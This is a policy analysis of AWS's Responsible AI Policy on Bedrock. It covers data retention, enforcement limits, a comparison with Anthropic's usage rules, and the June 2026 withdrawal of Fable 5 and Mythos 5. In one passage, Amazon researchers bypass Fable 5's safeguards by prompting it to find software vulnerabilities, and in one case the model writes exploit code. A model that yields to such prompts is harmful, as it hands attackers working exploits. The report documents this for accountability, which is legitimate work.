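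The full system was not ready at the announcement, and in early November AWS still described customer-held storage and keys on Bedrock as planned. In the meantime, eligible customers get zero data retention, so AWS does not store their prompts and outputs after answering a request. For Fable 5 and 5.1, this lasts until December 31, 2026, after which AWS will again keep all traffic for up to 30 days. AWS's September post limits zero retention for these two models to internal use. AWS also offers Fable 5.2 with zero retention to eligible customers, but its retention page gives no end date.

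The temporary arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's case for retention. If misuse shows up only across many sessions, nobody can look back for it at these companies until the new system is running. Stolen credentials are one of Anthropic's main reasons for keeping data, and a bank's credentials are valuable to thieves, so the risk remains even if, as Anthropic may reasonably think, large banks are unlikely to misuse its models on purpose.

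The finished system should work well when the customer is the victim, for example if an employee or a thief misuses its account. It offers much less protection when the company's own management is responsible, because the warning goes to the people breaking the rules. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if a customer ignores a warning, or whether AWS would find out.

### Violations that prompts do not show

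Even complete access to prompts would reveal only some violations. The text would show a threat against a named person and most attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Other violations depend on facts that AWS cannot see. A request to imitate an actor's voice looks the same whether or not the film studio has a licence. A product review may be an honest customer's draft or one of a thousand fakes, although the other fakes would be strong evidence of a violation if AWS had kept them.

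AWS can learn least from prompts about whether customers are meeting their duties on consequential decisions. For example, an employer's software might send job applications to a model and ask it to score each one out of ten. The requests would be the same whether a recruiter reads every application or the software automatically rejects everyone who scores below six. They also wouldn't show whether the employer tested the system for bias before using it.

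AWS is somewhat better placed to detect violations in its own hiring product, Amazon Connect Talent, where employers must review the AI's output. Because AWS runs the product, it could in principle design it to record whether anyone had opened an applicant's results. AWS would have no such record if an employer built its own tool on Bedrock.

AWS would have to ask that employer about its oversight, or wait for someone to complain. Applicants may not know that a model scored them, let alone that it ran on AWS, so a former employee, a regulator or a journalist is more likely to expose the problem.

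### Enforcement cases and the call for due diligence

There is no known public case of AWS suspending or removing a customer under the Responsible AI Policy. AWS may still have done so, because it contacts customers by email and a company that has lost access to a model has little reason to publicise it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often AWS enforces the policy, if at all.

The best-known removals are older and did not involve AI models. In January 2021 AWS suspended Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence. That July it shut down accounts linked to NSO Group, an Israeli company, after Amnesty International published research on NSO's Pegasus spyware. AWS was hosting both companies' systems. The cases show that it will sometimes remove a prominent customer, but they reveal little about how it would treat a lender that failed to test its model.

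Some shareholders want Amazon to investigate its customers more actively. The proposal that included concerns about Project Nimbus is part of a longer campaign for a report on customer due diligence, the checks a company makes on who its customers are and how they use its products. Earlier versions were requests for an independent assessment of whether customers' use of Amazon's surveillance, computer vision and cloud products contributed to human rights violations. Amazon's board opposed them, and shareholders voted them down in 2022 and 2023.

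Before selling a hiring or surveillance system, AWS could ask the customer who would review the system's results and what testing had been done. This due diligence could uncover violations that Bedrock's classifiers miss. The Responsible AI Policy already requires customers to answer such questions, but AWS has not committed to asking them unless it suspects a problem.

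## How the policy compares with other providers' rules and how far it controls access

Customers who use another company's model on Bedrock must follow that company's rules as well as AWS's. Anthropic's rules for Claude are much stricter than AWS's. Its *Usage Policy* applies to people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, groups its prohibitions under 15 headings and defines the human review that AWS leaves to the customer's judgement. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic announced an earlier revision in *Usage policy update* (2025), and it took effect in September 2025, when AWS's text was eight months old.

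### AWS's rules and Anthropic's

| | AWS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No lethal function without human authorisation or control | No designing, making or testing weapons; no software for targeting or fire control |
| Surveillance | No unlawful tracking, monitoring or identification; extra rules for police use of Rekognition | No tracking people without their consent, including by facial recognition; no predictive policing |
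| Cyberattacks | No specific ban in the AI policy; the 2021 Acceptable Use Policy applies | Detailed bans, including on malware and unauthorised searches for vulnerabilities |
| Elections | No specific rule | No false information about candidates or voting; no deceptive voter suppression; no mass automated calls that hide their artificial origin |
| High-risk decisions | Risk evaluation, testing and "appropriate" human oversight | Review by a qualified person who can change the result |
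| Disclosure to the people affected | No duty | Customers must tell people that they used AI |
| Stated sanctions | Content removal, suspension, termination | Warning, reduced access, suspension, termination |

The weapons rules differ most for defence contractors. AWS appears to allow a company to use a model to write fire-control software for a gun that soldiers operate, because a human controls the weapon. Anthropic forbids this regardless of who controls the weapon. But Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, so an army could have more freedom than its supplier. Since AWS also negotiates private contracts, neither company's published rules are a reliable guide to what governments may do.

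AWS's surveillance rules mostly depend on the law, while Anthropic's usually depend on whether the person consented. An employer that has Claude monitor its staff's emails would probably need their agreement, even where the law does not require it. Anthropic also bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions on arrests, charges and sentences. A court could use Claude to recommend the outcome of a civil case if a qualified person reviewed the recommendation, but not to recommend a prison sentence. AWS allows AI in both civil and criminal cases, subject to the same duty of appropriate oversight.

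Anthropic is clearer than AWS about security research. It permits lawful testing with the system owner's authorisation. But a team testing its own Claude chatbot needs Anthropic's prior authorisation to bypass Claude's guardrails.

Anthropic also has rules for models that control machines. If Claude steers a vehicle among people or adjusts a patient's drug dose without human approval, a qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must go into a safe state if it loses its connection. AWS's Service Terms state only that its AI services are not intended for hazardous environments.

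The lender that screens loan applications would face different rules if it used Claude. Credit is one of Anthropic's 11 high-risk areas, including creditworthiness scores that feed into the decision. A qualified loan officer would have to "meaningfully review" each recommendation before the lender acted on it. Clicking through hundreds an hour would almost certainly not count as meaningful review. The lender would also have to tell applicants that it had used AI. Anthropic waives the review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loan approvals.

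An applicant's protection can depend on which model the lender uses. If the lender switched to Amazon's own Nova models, its contracts would no longer impose either duty, although the law might still do so.

### Short policies and long ones

Usage policies already varied widely in 2024. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, by Kevin Klyman of Stanford, examined the policies that 30 developers had in place that April. Klyman read them line by line and listed 127 distinct prohibited uses, then reread them to mark which policies contained each one. He marked a policy only if its wording was nearly identical to the category.

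Disinformation and harassment appeared most often, in 26 policies each, while weapons and surveillance appeared in only seven each. Among developers that kept their model weights private, Anthropic listed 69 prohibited uses, more than any other. OpenAI and Cohere listed 46 each, and the start-up Writer listed 14. Klyman treated AWS's Responsible AI Policy and Acceptable Use Policy as a single policy. The counts measure detail better than strictness, because a general ban on harming people could cover dozens of uses but count only once.

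AWS has good reasons to keep its policy short. Its Service Terms listed more than 30 AI services in May 2026, including tools for translation, document scanning and speech. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI would be irrelevant to a customer that scans invoices. AWS also sells to police forces, hospitals and armies, whose lawful work would break many of Anthropic's rules. General wording can also cover misuse that nobody foresaw. An AI agent that cheats online sellers violates a ban on deception, even if AWS had not considered such agents when it wrote the ban.

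Detailed rules also need exceptions. Anthropic has had to add a long list of exclusions to its high-risk rules and run a verification programme for security professionals. Klyman warned that strict enforcement can keep out researchers and limit beneficial uses.

The main advantage of a long policy is that customers know in advance what they have to do. An engineer can build a system that waits for a loan officer's approval, but has to decide what "appropriate" means before building a system to that standard. A long policy is also easier to enforce. If a former employee reports that nobody reviewed the model's decisions, Anthropic can point to a specific duty the lender broke, whereas AWS would have to argue that the lender's oversight was inadequate.

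However, more detailed rules do not make violations easier to see in prompts, and people can disagree about what "meaningfully" means. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

AWS's range of services justifies a short list of bans, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the duty on consequential decisions vague. AWS has already written specific review rules for police use of Rekognition and for its hiring product. It could write similar rules for credit and housing decisions without affecting customers who use its services for other tasks, such as translating documents.

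### How rules stack on Bedrock

Under section 50.12.1 of the Service Terms, a customer accepts a model provider's terms by using its model. The clause was still in a copy that ConductAtlas accessed on October 8, 2026. The terms vary by provider. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock under its own commercial terms. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models and adds each model's licence.

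A customer that uses Claude on Bedrock has obligations to both AWS and Anthropic. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, dated August 2025, include its usage policy and its list of supported countries and regions. AWS's policy has no equivalent limit on where users may be. Anthropic's terms also require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use Claude. Anthropic may suspend a customer for violating its usage policy, even if AWS does not object.

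If a customer violates Anthropic's usage policy and someone sues Anthropic as a result, the customer must also cover that cost, in addition to anything it owes AWS. In return, Anthropic offers copyright protection for paid use of Claude, which AWS's own indemnity did not cover on Bedrock in May. Anthropic's exclusion for breaches is also narrower than AWS's. It applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the breach, so a customer that broke an unrelated rule would have a better chance of keeping its protection.

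The customer has to follow whichever rule is stricter on each point. A publisher using Claude to write erotic fiction about invented adults would comply with AWS's policy but violate Anthropic's, which bans sexually explicit content. It could move that work to a different model on Bedrock and keep using Claude for its accounting.

Klyman warned in 2024 that such differences between providers' rules could fragment the AI supply chain. AWS faces this problem when it checks Bedrock traffic, because the same story could be acceptable with one model and break the rules for another. A single standard would therefore not be enough to enforce every provider's rules.

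The arrangement is simpler for Claude Platform on AWS, which launched on May 11 (AWS, 2026). Customers sign in and pay through their AWS accounts, but Anthropic operates the service. Under Section 50.16, Anthropic's commercial terms, data processing addendum and usage policy govern its use. Whether the Responsible AI Policy also applies is unclear, though AWS could argue that it provides the service even if Anthropic runs it. The answer makes little practical difference, because Anthropic's rules are stricter on almost every point. Enforcement differs more, because Anthropic processes the traffic itself and does not have to rely on AWS to spot a violation.

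### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, every AWS customer lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although nobody had accused the customers of breaking a usage policy. The two shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted customers.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the withdrawal to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating an exploit. After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on June 12 that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic also asked AWS to suspend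 access, InfoQ reported, and AWS's other models were unaffected.

Anthropic tested the report's findings and concluded that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

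Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. A tester at the Japanese technology company Classmethod got a reply from the model on Bedrock on the afternoon of July 1, Tokyo time (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The model was listed as active in five AWS regions, up from two before the suspension, but two of the three ways of reaching it still returned errors.

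The episode shows that AWS can cut off a model for all its customers within hours. But the US government and Anthropic made the decision, and it didn't depend on any customer's conduct, so a bank that followed every rule lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. The bank also had no obvious claim against Anthropic, whose Bedrock terms allow suspension when the law prohibits the service and exclude liability for the resulting losses.

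The Responsible AI Policy could not have done what the government wanted, because it restricts what people do with AI, not who can use it. AWS lets customers start using most models without approval and looks for violations afterwards. Vetting, as with Mythos 5, lets a provider turn people away before they can do any harm. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check the nationality of AI users.

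Governments can also require companies to enforce their own usage policies, but Klyman found that neither the EU AI Act nor the voluntary US commitments did so. Chinese rules, by contrast, required generative AI providers to act against illegal use with warnings, limits and suspensions.

### Switching providers and downloading models

A company that AWS suspends can try to get Claude from another supplier, since Anthropic also sells Fable models directly and through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. AWS may tell Anthropic how a customer uses Claude, as long as it leaves out the customer's content, but the Service Terms do not commit AWS to sharing this information.

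A ban by Anthropic should go further, because its policy forbids banned customers from returning through a different account. But the customer could still use other companies' models. The contractor writing fire-control software might lose access to Claude everywhere but keep using another model on Bedrock without violating AWS's policy.

Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, are harder to control. The Qwen models that AWS sells on Bedrock are also available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A customer that runs one on its own computers avoids Bedrock's abuse detection and doesn't need an AWS account that Amazon could suspend. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's study released the weights of their main models, and some put use restrictions in the licence. A developer could sue over a breach of the licence, but it would first have to discover the breach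 and could not switch off the copy.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude on-premises* that Amazon itself published an open model, Ergo, in the same week as its annual AWS conference in December. Whatever Ergo's licence prohibits, Amazon cannot suspend a downloaded copy as it can suspend a Bedrock account. Cornelißen recommends open models to organisations that need to keep working if a provider withdraws its service. Open models would also help a customer that had lost its service for misusing it.

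### Claude in customers' own data centres

On December 2, 2026, AWS began offering Claude through AWS AI Factories, which are AI systems it installs in customers' data centres. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer supplies the space and power, and AWS runs the equipment. The customer can also share the equipment with a group it chooses, such as the government agencies in a national AI programme. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

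This gives customers less independence than running an open model. They reach Claude through Bedrock, and Cornelißen notes that AWS and Anthropic still decide which models each country can have. Neither company describes a version that works without any outside connection. The Responsible AI Policy presumably still applies, since it covers AI services that AWS provides, wherever the hardware is. Similarly, the usual terms for each service apply on Outposts, an older product that puts AWS equipment on customers' premises, and AWS may remove the equipment if the customer breaches those terms.

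AWS could therefore still cut off a customer, but it may find it harder to detect violations that would justify doing so. It advertises the new hardware as having "Zero Operator Access", meaning that AWS staff cannot see what customers are processing. Cornelißen found no independent check of that promise. Automated abuse detection could in principle run inside the customer's building without letting anyone read the prompts. Human review, which Anthropic requires for Fable models unless a customer has an exemption, would be much harder to arrange. AWS would need to make an exception to its promise of no access for its staff to read flagged requests. Otherwise, it would have to rely on automated warnings or the customer's own account of what happened.
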